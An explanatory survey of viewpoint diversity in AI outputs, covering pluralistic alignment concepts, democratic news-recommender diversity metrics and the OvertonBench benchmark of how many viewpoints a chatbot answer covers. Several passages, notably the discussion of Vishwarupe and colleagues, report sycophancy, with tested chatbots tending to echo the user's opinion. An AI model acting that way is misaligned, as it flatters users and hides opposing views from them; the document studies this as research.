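# What viewpoint diversity in AI outputs is for, and how to measure each aim

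## Four aims for viewpoint diversity and three ways a model can supply it

Viewpoint diversity in AI outputs is the extent to which an AI system's answers present or reflect more than one position on a contested question. A viewpoint includes both a position and the reasons its holders give for it. Most research on viewpoint diversity concerns large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Much of this research is called *pluralistic alignment*, where "alignment" means fitting a system's behaviour to people's intentions and values, and "pluralistic" refers to the disagreement among those people.

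The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses the example of whether a city should expand car-free streets. It outlines three positions: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, and keep current access. Suppose the city will vote on the plan next month, residents are asking a chatbot about it, and four parties complain that the chatbot should give more viewpoints.

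A student writing an essay wants to know why anyone would oppose the plan. An official who polices referendum campaigns worries that a chatbot used by half the city favors one side, and would be content if the chatbot said very little. An association of residents with limited mobility wants the answer to include its objections, and wants a way to correct the chatbot when it gets them wrong. The town council needs to settle the dispute with a proposal it can pass. A reply that lists six positions with their reasons would satisfy the student, but it might not help the council decide, and it might reduce the association's objections to one garbled sentence out of twelve.

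### What has to be true afterwards

The four complaints correspond to four aims: understanding, persuasion, voice and collective decision-making. The aims are easiest to tell apart by the result each one requires after people have used the system.

When the aim is understanding, the reader must be able to state the opposing case and the reasons for it, but need not agree with it or like the people who hold it. The case can be worth knowing even without a large following. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that diversity means keeping several valid ways of knowing and interpreting, as well as representing people fairly, because a mix of viewpoints guards against collective blind spots. For example, a traffic engineer's argument about where the displaced cars will go belongs in the student's answer even if no group of voters has ever made it.

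The official wants to limit persuasion, so that nobody's opinion changes because the chatbot gave only one side. A similar case occurred in the Netherlands, although the regulator was a privacy authority and not an electoral one. Before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared four well-known chatbots with two established online voting tools, Kieskompas and StemWijzer. Its press release, *AP warns* (2025), reports that either the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA was the top match in over 56% of cases, and in more than 80% for one chatbot. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) reports that some other parties hardly appeared even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly. A test that averaged the recommendations along a left–right scale might have missed much of this problem, because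 the PVV is on the far right and GroenLinks-PvdA is on the left. The authority recorded what the chatbots recommended but not how people voted, so its study does not show how many voters took the advice.

Persuasion can also be read as a goal. Suppose a resident who supports car-free streets reads the disabled-access argument against them for the first time and changes their mind. Someone who wants strong opposing arguments to change minds would call that a success. The campaign official, who sees only that a chatbot shifted a voter's opinion, would investigate. A measured change of opinion therefore can't be scored until someone specifies which reading applies, and even then it still matters whether the resident saw the best arguments on both sides.

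Voice requires that the system represent a group's views and that the group be able to affect the system. Failures often begin while the system is being built. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, use the term *perspectival homogenization* for any step in building a system that shuts out or weakens relevant disagreement without good reason. When developers settle disputes among annotators (the people who label training data) by majority vote, they discard the minority's labels, even though the minority may be better informed. Fazelpour and Fleisher cite models that too often flag posts in African American English as toxic. They also distinguish belonging to a group from having the knowledge that comes with its situation, so putting one wheelchair user on a rating panel is not enough to give the association a voice. They argue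 mainly that preserving disagreement improves accuracy, even in tasks with a right answer, which brings part of the case for voice close to the case for good decisions.

Collective decision-making requires a group to reach a decision that its members accept, or one that is correct. A decision can meet one standard without meeting the other. For example, a compromise over delivery hours might win every councillor's vote but do nothing about traffic. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), a critique of language models in democratic discourse, warns that measures of a discussion's procedure and outcome cover only the participants present. Organisers of human assemblies address this at recruitment through stratified random selection, drawing people by lot within each relevant group. Developers who set several language models to debate one another cannot do this, and the models tend to grow more alike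 during the debate even when assigned different personas. Their convergence may have "aligned positions that were never meaningfully apart".

### Three forms of pluralism

The usual terms for how a model can handle disagreement come from *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap that defines three forms of pluralism in models. The car-free question can illustrate all three.

**Overton pluralism** means giving all the reasonable answers. It is named after the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. An answer to a question *x* counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The window *W(x)* is the set of all such answers, and a response is Overton-pluralistic when it contains the whole set. A single reply can do this by laying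 out broad expansion, expansion with exemptions and current access. A reply's *coverage* is how much of the window it contains. The weakness of this approach is that someone has to decide which answers belong in the window, and including too many produces false balance. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, but add that the models of the time were bad at that.

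**Steerable pluralism** means taking a given viewpoint on request. The model receives a question *x* and an attribute *a*, such as a value, a school of thought or a group, and its response has to reflect *a* faithfully. A resident might ask for an answer that puts access for people with limited mobility first, and the model would reason from that priority throughout. Faithfulness is the hard part because, as Wu and Bodhwani point out, a model that changes its answer when a group is named may only be relying on a stereotype, so the change alone is not evidence of faithfulness. Developers also have to decide which attributes to refuse.

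**Distributional pluralism** concerns many samples. For a chosen population *g*, the model should give each answer *y* about as often as those people do:

P_model(y | x, g) ≈ P_human(y | x, g)

If 50% of residents favour broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% would keep current access, a model that matches them should give those answers about 500, 300 and 200 times in a thousand runs. This suits researchers who simulate survey respondents, but it suits a general-purpose chatbot less well. Nobody has said which population ChatGPT should match, and it would give a popular but harmful opinion as often as people hold it. Sorensen and colleagues found that nearly every model they tested matched survey answers less closely after alignment training. For Gemma 7B, the distance from US respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52, where 0 means identical shares of each answer.

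The forms can conflict, as the roadmap acknowledges for Overton and distributional pluralism. An Overton model includes the case for current access in every answer, while a distributional model presents only that case in one answer out of five. A resident who asks the distributional model once will most likely hear only about broad expansion.

### Why the forms leave the aim open

All three definitions describe outputs and leave out what happens to the person reading them. The roadmap's reasons for wanting pluralism do not fill this gap, because they support different aims. It first argues that "customization necessitates pluralism", since users want systems that fit them. It also cites technical benefits, since the standard method of training on human ratings fits a model to an average preference and discards the variation as noise. It adds that general-purpose systems need testing against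 more than one objective. The roadmap also defends "pluralism as a value itself" and holds that "AI systems should reflect human diversity".

These reasons only partly match the four aims. Reflecting human diversity serves the aim of voice. In the same paragraph, Sorensen and colleagues write that exposure to diverse ideas "also improves deliberation", which serves understanding or collective decision-making. They raise influence on users in their discussion of Overton pluralism, noting that chatbots give confident but inconsistent advice and that this affects people's judgments. Customization serves none of the four aims, since a user whose chatbot is tuned to their own outlook may be very pleased and never meet an opposing argument. A year later, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) no longer listed better deliberation in its summary of the case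 for pluralism. The reasons it gave were customization, truer modelling of the data, the democratic value of pluralism, and the risk of everyone relying on near-identical algorithms.

The roadmap explicitly disclaims any attempt "to delineate exactly to whom or what to align", which is a defensible limit for a paper setting out definitions. But a developer therefore cannot tell from the form of pluralism what purpose it serves. A model with excellent steerable pluralism has the same steerability score whether the student asks it for the best case against car-free streets, a campaign has it write five hundred one-sided leaflets, the association checks how it argues on their behalf, or the council has it stand in for residents who did not come to the meeting.

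Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) raise a related objection in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*. They argue that the forms are properties of a whole set of responses, whereas a user sees one reply at a time, in a conversation, usually after revealing an opinion. Models trained on human ratings are prone to *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they already believe. For example, a chatbot might agree with every supporter of car-free streets and with every opponent. Its pooled answers would reproduce the city's spread of opinion very well, but it would show no resident a view other than their own.

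That is a strong argument against treating distributional pluralism as evidence of understanding or of protection from one-sided influence. It is weaker against Overton pluralism, because a single reply can cover the whole window, though a model that starts with three positions may still drop two of them once the user gets annoyed. Vishwarupe and colleagues want models to state the limits of any view they express, make value conflicts explicit, and revise a position in response to reasons rather than pressure. They ran a small test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. Both models tended to follow the user's opinion and scored poorly on revising for good reasons. To score such a test, someone must decide what counts as a good reason, a difficulty the researchers acknowledge.

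### Whose views, and measured on what

A measure of any of the three forms needs a *reference population*, the people whose views or ratings define success. In Wu and Bodhwani's taxonomy, the first layer is the objective, which is one of the three forms, and the second is the reference population, which may be a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup such as an age band. A claim that a model "is pluralistic" can be tested only once both are specified.

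They use a hypothetical example to show how much the second choice matters. Two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question. In the first group 80% say yes, and in the second 20% do. A model predicts 20% for the first and 80% for the second. The actual and predicted averages are both 50%, so the model's error for the whole population is zero, even though it is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. If the groups were drivers and wheelchair users, a city that checked only the average would not notice that the model had swapped their opinions.

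Even with a correct estimate of what people think, designers still have to decide how a system should use it. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish four aims that they say are not interchangeable: estimating how common each view is, giving every view equal visibility, improving a minority's access, and doing the best for the worst-served group. For example, bringing forward a neglected argument might suit a tool for public deliberation, but it would make a survey simulator inaccurate.

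The remaining choice is what to observe.

| What the tester observes | On the car-free question | Aim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | Which positions the reply sets out, and with what reasons | Voice (representation only); a precondition for understanding |
| Many samples | How often each position comes up | Voice (representation only) |
| The reader | Whether a supporter can now state the opponents' case; whether the supporter's opinion moved | Understanding; persuasion |
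| The group | Whether councillors accept a proposal, and whether it later cuts traffic | Collective decision-making |

Answers and samples are easy to collect, and a developer can score them without recruiting readers, but they fall short of what most of the aims require. A model that matches the 50, 30 and 20% could still attach the wrong reasons to every position, so a match does not show that it knows why people hold them. The table also omits whether a group can affect the system. Outputs cannot show this, so a tester would have to look at what the developer does when the association complains.

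Published work concentrates on two of the three forms, distributional and steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani searched for research available by 14 October 2026 and found 70 works on or close to pluralistic alignment. Only 29 specified both a form of pluralism and an empirically grounded reference population. Some tested more than one combination of form and population, which gives 38 entries: 18 for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable and 4 for Overton. All four Overton entries use a whole population, so no work in the sample tested whether a model covers the views that a particular country or subgroup finds reasonable.

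Wu and Bodhwani warn that their counts describe their own search, not the whole field, and that a higher count does not make a line of research more important. Their rule for including papers may have excluded some of the Overton work. Researchers who want to match national opinion can use existing surveys, but a list of reasonable positions checked by real people has to be gathered question by question. Wu and Bodhwani's survey also has no category for studies of what happens to readers or groups, but they recommend such studies for future work because comparing fixed responses cannot show whether users can discover alternative views.

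### The complaint about missing theory

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) reported in a talk, *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, that many efforts to bring varied perspectives into alignment were "not at all rooted in any theoretical understanding of value pluralism". Psychologists, economists and anthropologists have long studied the subject. Developers had to decide what counts as a value, which people to ask, how to measure their answers and how to resolve conflicts between them. They made these decisions on implicit assumptions, with little justification for choosing one option over another. Kasirzadeh argued that without a theory, there is no basis for calling one pluralistic method better than another.

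Later evidence fits the complaint, with reservations. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, and 91% named no specific group whose values the system should follow. The papers cover value alignment in general and were published up to 2024, so they predate much of the pluralism research that Wu and Bodhwani counted. The 79% is also best read as "most", because annotators did not reliably agree on whether a paper defined value. Pairs of annotators gave the same answer about 75% of the time, but their agreement beyond chance was low (a kappa of 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing would give).

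*Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) separates *first-order* choices, about which values to build in and how to measure them, from *second-order* choices, about who has the authority to make the first-order choices and by what process. On this account, no single implementation of pluralism is correct, and trying to make everyone converge on one would contradict pluralism itself. Kasirzadeh warns of "pluralistic value-washing", in which a system built around one view is presented as reflecting many. As a remedy, Kasirzadeh proposes a disclosure called a "value card", based on the framework's components, which would let outsiders track a developer's choices.

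## News recommenders: choosing the aim before the measure

Kasirzadeh's complaint that chatbot developers choose a method without a theory behind it also applied to news recommenders, the software that selects which articles each reader sees on a news site or app. Engineers usually measured the diversity of these selections as dissimilarity, the average distance between articles in topic or wording. By that measure, a football result, a recipe and a weather warning make a diverse list, even though they contain no disagreement. In *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, Helberger (2019) began with democratic theory and asked what news should do for citizens before asking how varied it should be.

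### Four models of a democratic recommender

The liberal model starts from individual freedom, so citizens decide for themselves what to read, even if they pick celebrity news and cat videos. The recommender should follow their interests, protect their privacy and let them change its settings. Readers still need basic political information, above all before elections. The recommender must not exclude an opinion on purpose, but it can rank popular opinions highest. Helberger also sees a use for the filter bubble, a personalised feed that shows people only what suits them, because it may work as an "expertise bubble" for a specialist.

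Participatory theorists expect more of citizens, who have to take part in public life and so need to know about it. Editors use the recommender to draw attention to what people ought to know. The recommender should include society's main viewpoints in proportion to their following, and it may nudge a reader who spends all evening on celebrity news towards political news. Articles can be emotional if that gets people involved.

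In the deliberative model, people form and revise their opinions by arguing with one another. Helberger wants a deliberative recommender to represent viewpoints equally, however many people hold them, and in a calm and impartial tone. It should also show each reader ideas that are new to them. To find views that oppose the reader's own, it could use personal data, which critics blame for filter bubbles.

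Helberger only sketches the critical model. Its supporters think calm, reasonable debate favours people who already have power. A critical recommender therefore gives extra prominence to marginalised groups and includes provocative writing. Helberger thinks such a system is unlikely to develop under normal market conditions, but suggests that campaign groups or public broadcasters might want one.

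These models only partly match the four aims for chatbots. The deliberative model is closest to understanding and collective decision-making, and the critical model to voice. The participatory model combines voice with understanding. The liberal model mostly supports customisation, which serves none of the four. A system can therefore succeed under one model and fail under another. Helberger points out that a recommender that follows readers' interests works well by liberal standards and very poorly by participatory ones, and concludes that there is "no gold standard".

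### Five measures and their targets

In *Recommenders with a mission* (2020), Vrijenhoek, Möller, Helberger and colleagues proposed five measures based on the four models.

Calibration compares what a reader has read before with what the system recommends now, by topic or by complexity. A score of 0 means the two match exactly.

Fragmentation measures how much the stories recommended to different readers differ. Software groups articles about the same event into "story chains", then checks how much two readers' lists overlap, giving more weight to stories near the top. The score is 0 when everyone gets the same stories and 1 when they have none in common.

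Activation estimates how stirring the articles are. A sentiment program rates each text from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), and the measure ignores the sign, so a very negative article counts as much as a very positive one. It compares the average for the recommended articles with the average for all available articles.

Representation compares the share of each opinion in the feed with a target share.

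The alternative voices metric concerns who speaks or appears in the news. It is the share of the pool's mentions of minority people that reaches the feed, divided by the same share for everyone else. If a feed includes 20% of the available mentions of minority people and 10% of the other mentions, the score is 2.

The table gives the score that each democratic model requires. A dash means that Vrijenhoek and colleagues set no target.

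| Measure | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration by topic | Near 0 | High | – | – |
| Calibration by complexity | Near 0 | Near 0 | – | – |
| Fragmentation | High | Low | Low | – |
| Activation | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Representation | – | Existing shares | Equal shares | Inverted shares |
| Alternative voices | – | Medium | – | High |

If a reader has only ever opened football stories and now receives only football stories, calibration by topic is 0. Under the liberal model, this respects the reader's choice, but under the participatory model it keeps a citizen away from public affairs. A low fragmentation score, by contrast, is good under the participatory and deliberative models, because people who have seen the same stories can discuss them. Under the liberal model, it suggests that the recommendations don't reflect differences in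 what people want.

### One feed against three targets

Representation shows most clearly how the aim decides the score. Vrijenhoek and colleagues calculate it with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one set of shares is from another:

D(p, q) = Σ p(o) × ln( p(o) / q(o) )

Here *o* runs over the opinions, *p(o)* is the target share of an opinion and *q(o)* is its share in the feed. Each term compares the two shares and weights the result by the target share. The total is 0 when all shares match, and it has no upper limit. If the feed omits an opinion, the formula divides by zero, so researchers adjust *q* slightly to avoid zeros.

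Suppose that in another city 70% of residents want many more car-free streets, 20% want them with exemptions and 10% want to keep current access. A local news feed gives these opinions 60%, 30% and 10% of its coverage. Under the participatory model the target is society's own shares:

0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) = 0.108 − 0.081 + 0 ≈ 0.03

Under the deliberative model, each opinion should get a third of the coverage. The three terms become −0.196, 0.035 and 0.401, and the score is 0.24. The third opinion has the largest term because it gets a tenth of the coverage instead of a third.

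The critical model makes each share proportional to 1 divided by the original. That gives 1.43, 5 and 10, or about 9%, 30% and 61% when scaled to add up to 100%. The score is now 0.94, again because of the third opinion. The same feed is nearly perfect or poor depending on the target.

The target also decides which of two feeds is better. The second row below is a feed that gives all three opinions equal coverage.

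| Coverage in the feed | Against society's shares | Against equal shares | Against inverted shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| One third each | 0.30 | 0 | 0.22 |

The second feed is about eleven times worse than the first by the participatory standard but perfect by the deliberative one. A different formula would not remove the problem. Total variation distance, which is common in opinion survey research, also needs a target.

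The shares in the example come from residents, but Vrijenhoek and colleagues calculate theirs from the pool of available articles. If a newspaper has published almost nothing in favour of current access, a feed that copies this imbalance gets a perfect participatory score. Vrijenhoek and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not correct for bias in the pool. The formula also treats opinions as unrelated categories, although residents who want exemptions share more of the majority's view than defenders of current access do.

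### Ranked lists and the systems of 2025 and 2026

The original measures used different scales, and only fragmentation accounted for the order of articles. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues rebuilt them in *RADio* (2022) to fix both problems, and a longer version (2024) explains the method in full. *RADio* replaces the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which compares each set of shares with the average of the two. The result is between 0 and 1 and is the same whichever set comes first. On this scale, before any adjustment for order, the 60–30–10 feed scores about 0.10 against society's shares, 0.28 against equal shares and 0.55 against inverted ones.

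RADio weights each article by 1 divided by its place in the list, because readers are less likely to see items further down. In a list of ten articles, one article defending current access would count for 34% of the total weight at the top and 3% at the bottom. An unweighted count would give it 10% in either place.

The formulas are more precise than the data used in them. In their test on Microsoft News articles, Vrijenhoek and colleagues used mentions of politicians and parties as a stand-in for viewpoints. They counted a person as a minority voice if the software could not link the name to a Wikipedia page. That rule would count an obscure company director as a minority voice but not a famous campaigner for disabled people's rights.

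Researchers then built recommenders for particular democratic models. In *D-RDW*, Li, Heitz and colleagues (2025) designed one for the deliberative model and tested it on data from the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet*. Editors set quotas, and the software looks for a list of 20 articles that meets them. The quotas in the test included 15% of articles mentioning governing parties, 15% opposition parties and 15% both. Fragmentation, which is lower when readers' lists have more stories in common, was 0.394, compared with 0.61 to 0.63 for three standard neural recommenders.

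Its representation score was 0.556, compared with 0.36 to 0.37 for the neural systems. Li and colleagues count this higher divergence from the pool of available articles as a success. A balanced list has to differ from the pool, because about 79% of the available articles mentioned no political party or politician and under 1% mentioned only the opposition. But a list that mentioned only governing parties would differ from it too. Better evidence is that the system exactly hit its target on a separate measure of how unevenly the articles were spread across the party categories. Li and colleagues also aimed for high activation, whereas Vrijenhoek and colleagues want it low under the deliberative model. Both choices have some basis in Helberger, who asks for both a rational tone and a diversity of emotions.

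*Democratizing News Recommenders* (Hardy, Padó and colleagues, 2026) scored the same systems under all four models, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 is best. One simple system recommended articles close to the average of what a user had read. It scored 0.604 under the liberal model and 0.365 under the deliberative one. Another system sorted all articles into 50 groups and picked one article at random from each group. It scored 0.869 under the deliberative model.

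Hardy and colleagues' own system predicts the kind of article a user will read next, then reverses some of that article's features, such as political leaning or sentiment, before searching for matches. With the settings that best suited the deliberative model, it scored 0.561, far below the random picks. They say its advantage is control, because a newsroom can move it towards a different model without retraining the system.

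The reading-history system also had the highest score under the critical model, 0.570, although it was built to recommend articles like those a user had already read. Hardy and colleagues suggest that averaging a user's history leads the system to recommend articles generic enough to challenge dominant narratives. A simpler explanation is that their scoring for the critical model rewarded any large divergence from the pool, and a narrow list can diverge widely without including any neglected views. Vrijenhoek and colleagues had warned in 2020 that maximising divergence was not enough, which is why they inverted the shares.

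Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron (2025), in *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations*, varied the angle from which articles covered a story, such as economics or morality. On Brazilian data, the strongest setting raised divergence from the pool from 45.1 to 49.8 on a 100-point scale. But the system became worse at distinguishing articles that users clicked from those they did not, with its score falling from 78.1 to 66.8, where guessing would score 50. On Danish data, the most personalised setting produced the highest divergence. Dattawad and colleagues say that high divergence is desirable only under some goals.

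### Conflict that no target removes

Sax (2022) objects in *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* that the field drew on too narrow a range of theories. Liberal and deliberative theorists ask how a society can settle disagreements rationally and legitimately. Agonism, most closely associated with the political philosopher Chantal Mouffe, holds that conflict is a permanent part of politics, and that democratic institutions should make it productive and keep every apparent consensus open to challenge.

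Helberger's critical model includes part of this, since it favours angry tones and marginalised voices, and the 2024 version of RADio adds that opponents should see one another as adversaries rather than enemies. But none of the five measures detects whether viewpoints confront each other. Two articles that rebut each other's arguments get the same representation score as two that address different points.

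Sax also asks who controls the recommender, whether readers can contest that control, and whether a newsroom should use one at all. A feed could meet every target under the critical model while the groups it features have no say over the targets, which is a serious gap if the aim is voice.

The contrast with deliberative theory may be less sharp than Mouffe makes it. Sax cites the media scholar Lincoln Dahlberg, who argues that Mouffe reads the deliberative tradition too narrowly and that it has more room for contestation and emotional speech than she allows. His defense of the theory does not change the measures, which still require low activation and equal shares from a deliberative recommender.

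### What the measures leave out about readers

A more basic limit is that activation depends on an article's effect on the reader, which Vrijenhoek and colleagues acknowledge they had "no direct way of measuring". They assumed that emotional writing stirs emotion in readers and so makes them more willing to act, though they noted that anger can also make people withdraw. Representation has the same limit because it measures which opinions the feed offered, not whether anybody read or understood them.

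*It Ain't Easy* reports an experiment with 715 people that tested part of the assumption. The researchers varied how much activating language the news contained and how many alternative voices it included. They then measured support for policies, tolerance of political outcomes and of other groups, and political participation. The effects were very small at best. People saw the news only once, so months of a different feed might still change them. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a good activation or alternative-voices score as evidence that readers have become more tolerant or active.

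### From a list to a single answer

A recommender selects articles that other people wrote, while a chatbot writes the answer itself. Choosing an aim and then a target carries over easily to chatbots, but the unit of measurement does not. Vrijenhoek and colleagues say that no single recommendation has to cover the full spectrum, as long as all of them together do. Vishwarupe and colleagues objected that a chatbot's user sees one reply at a time.

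A chatbot might give exactly one opinion per answer, in proportion to the 70–20–10 split. Its pooled answers would match the distribution of views in society, so their divergence would be 0. Scoring each answer separately on the Jensen–Shannon scale and averaging the scores would give about 0.53. The pooled score describes distributional pluralism, while the average describes what users receive in individual answers. Reporting only one of these figures in a benchmark therefore favors one aim over the other.

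Calibration needs the most care, because a score that rewards matching the opinions a user has already revealed would reward sycophancy. Matching an answer's complexity to the reader is harmless and often useful. Fragmentation applies well to chatbots, since a tester can check whether supporters and opponents of car-free streets receive the same considerations when they ask the same question. Alternative voices is harder to apply, because a chatbot usually paraphrases a group instead of quoting its members. Vrijenhoek and colleagues acknowledge that even in news, a mention of a group may be hostile or come from someone else's perspective.

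A chatbot also has no pool of articles to supply the target shares, so testers have to take them from a reference population. The developer then has to choose between existing, equal and inverted shares. Vrijenhoek and colleagues leave this choice to each media company, which makes it with its editors in line with its mission. A company whose chatbot serves students, campaigners and town councils has no single mission to guide the choice, so it would need to set the target separately for each use.

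## OvertonBench: counting the viewpoints one answer represents

A newsroom can set a target share for each opinion and count its articles against that target. To assess a single chatbot answer, somebody must first find out which opinions people hold and then decide whether the answer represents them. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, had members of the public do both. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, scores Overton pluralism (one answer containing every reasonable viewpoint) from 0 to 1.

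### From votes to viewpoints

The researchers recruited 1,208 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The sample resembled the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Of the 60 questions, 15 came from Model Slant, a study of perceived political bias in chatbots. These are about disputes such as gun control, tariffs and the death penalty. The other 45 came from PRISM, a collection of questions that people in many countries asked chatbots. Most of these are about everyday values, such as whether piracy is theft or whether family should always stick together.

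Each participant received three questions. For each one, they wrote their own view in 75 to 300 characters, then read answers from eight models in random order. They rated every answer from 1 to 5 on the question "To what extent is your perspective represented in this response?" Finally, they voted agree, disagree or neutral on at least ten statements that other participants had written. The study collected 28,992 ratings of model answers, with about 60 people answering each question.

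OvertonBench counts each group of people who voted alike as one viewpoint. Software forms the groups using a method adapted from Polis, an online tool for public consultations. It starts a new group when someone's votes are far from those of every existing group, and it merges groups that are very similar. The number of viewpoints therefore varies by question, and among the political questions it ranges from 3 on trans rights to 19 on firing government workers.

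This has an advantage over comparing the wording of statements, because two residents might object to car-free streets in completely different words but would still end up in the same group if they agreed with the same statements. The groups are also reasonably cohesive. Participants approved of 85% of the statements from their own group and disapproved of 6%. For statements from other groups, they approved of 49% and disapproved of 38%. The 49% approval suggests that many neighbouring viewpoints have a lot in common.

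A viewpoint counts as covered if its group gives the answer a mean rating of at least 4 ("mostly represented"). The paper's formal definition is slightly different and requires a majority of the people who hold the viewpoint to feel represented. If three people in a group rate an answer 5 and two rate it 1, most of them feel fully represented, but the mean is 3.4, so the viewpoint counts as missing.

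### Plain and weighted coverage

For a model *M* and a question *x*, with *W(x)* as the set of viewpoints, coverage is the fraction of viewpoints that the answer covers:

Coverage(M, x) = (1 / |W(x)|) × Σ 1{y ∈ M(x)}

The sum runs over every viewpoint *y* in *W(x)*. The term 1{y ∈ M(x)} is 1 if the answer covers *y* and 0 if it does not. The OvertonScore is the average coverage over all *n* questions:

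OvertonScore(M) = (1 / n) × Σ Coverage(M, xᵢ)

Every viewpoint counts equally here, however few people hold it. The weighted version replaces the equal weights with *s(y)*, the share of participants who hold *y*:

Weighted coverage(M, x) = Σ s(y) × 1{y ∈ M(x)}

Poole-Dayan and colleagues illustrate the difference with gun control, where the votes produced six viewpoints. Suppose an answer covers two of them: that stricter laws would reduce violence, which about 61% of participants believed, and a mixed position, held by about 5%, that accepts some regulation but affirms the constitutional right to bear arms. Plain coverage is 2/6, or 0.33, and weighted coverage is about 0.66. They present this example as hypothetical, but the figures match the result for OpenAI's o4-mini. The other seven models scored 0 on this question because no group gave any of their answers a mean rating of 4.

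On their poster, Poole-Dayan and colleagues describe three groups on a question about carbon emissions: 49 people who wanted strict rules, 3 who wanted regulation balanced against economic impact, and 8 who wanted companies left free to emit. The o4-mini answer argued for strict rules and covered only the largest group. Llama 4 Maverick recommended a balanced approach and covered only the smallest. Both have a plain score of 0.33, but the weighted score is 0.82 for o4-mini and 0.05 for Llama 4 Maverick. Each model took a position, and the people who shared it felt represented. So a high rating from one group is not evidence that an answer laid out several viewpoints.

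Very small groups have a large effect on the plain score. On a question about Russia as an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick each covered four of the eight viewpoints. Llama's four accounted for 86% of participants and Claude's four for 7%. About 59 people answered, so that 7% was four people, one for each viewpoint.

Someone in a group of one may have voted carelessly, or may be the only wheelchair user in the sample. These cases can't be told apart from the votes, and the check on group cohesion leaves out groups of one. Deleting such groups would be a poor solution, because a community that makes up 2% of the population contributes about one person to a sample of 60. A serious test of voice would require recruiting extra people from small communities.

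### Scores for eight models

The table shows scores after a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of each question.

| Model | All questions, plain | All questions, weighted | Political questions, plain | PRISM questions, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 | 0.219 | 0.492 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.440 | 0.309 | 0.433 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.397 | 0.519 | 0.289 | 0.433 |
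| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.492 | 0.268 | 0.442 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.486 | 0.358 | 0.395 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.442 | 0.226 | 0.445 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.484 | 0.261 | 0.427 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 0.350 | 0.429 | 0.282 | 0.367 |

On the plain measure, the scores range from 0.35 to just over 0.41. Only Gemma's differs from the average by more than chance would explain, so the order of the other seven models means little.

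A model that covered exactly one viewpoint on every question would score 0.169, and all the models did better than that. But a model that covered only the largest group on every question would get a weighted score of 0.524, and only DeepSeek V3 beat that, narrowly. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also pooled the models, counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight answers covered it. The pooled score was 0.687, or 0.768 when weighted. On an average question, the holders of about three viewpoints in ten found none of the eight answers adequate.

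The answers could fall short even if they left no viewpoints out. People who hold the same viewpoint can disagree about whether an answer represents it, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that this noise makes a mean of 4 harder to reach in large groups. No one has shown that a perfect score is possible. The researchers made up the answer that scores 1.0 on the carbon question as an illustration, and participants never rated it. A resident who wants cars kept out of the centre might give a 3 to any answer that treats the opposing case with equal respect.

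The choice of questions matters more than the small gaps in the overall ranking. DeepSeek V3 came last on the political questions and first on the PRISM questions, while o4-mini came first on the political questions and second to last on the PRISM questions. A developer who wants a chatbot for election questions would learn little from the overall ranking. In an earlier version of the study, with 100 people and 30 questions, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found o4-mini best overall. The rating threshold matters less, since lowering it from 4 to 3.6 left the same three models at the top.

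### The automated judge

Collecting new human ratings for every model is slow and expensive, so the researchers tested whether a language model could predict them. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is given what a participant wrote and their ratings of seven answers, and predicts their rating of an eighth. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, compared with 0.70 for averaging the person's seven other ratings, so most of its accuracy comes from how generously the person rates in general.

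To test how the judge would handle a new model, Poole-Dayan and colleagues replaced one model's human ratings at a time with the judge's predictions and recalculated the scores. The new rankings had an average correlation of 0.88 with the human ranking, where 1 means the same order. That figure overstates the judge's accuracy, because the other seven models kept their human ratings in each run.

The paper also lists the judge's score for each model beside the human score. When the eight models are ranked by the judge's scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26. Much of the drop comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is seventh by the human scores and first by the judge's. Without it, the correlation is about 0.68. The human scores on these questions are so close together that modest errors change the ranking. Three of the judge's top four models were also in the human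 top four, which supports the researchers' recommendation to use the judge to screen many versions of a model before a human study of the finalists.

The judge has been tested only on the 15 political questions. It also needs people's written views and ratings for each question, so it can score a new model on existing questions but cannot extend the benchmark to a new topic or country. Its errors differed very slightly between supporters of different parties.

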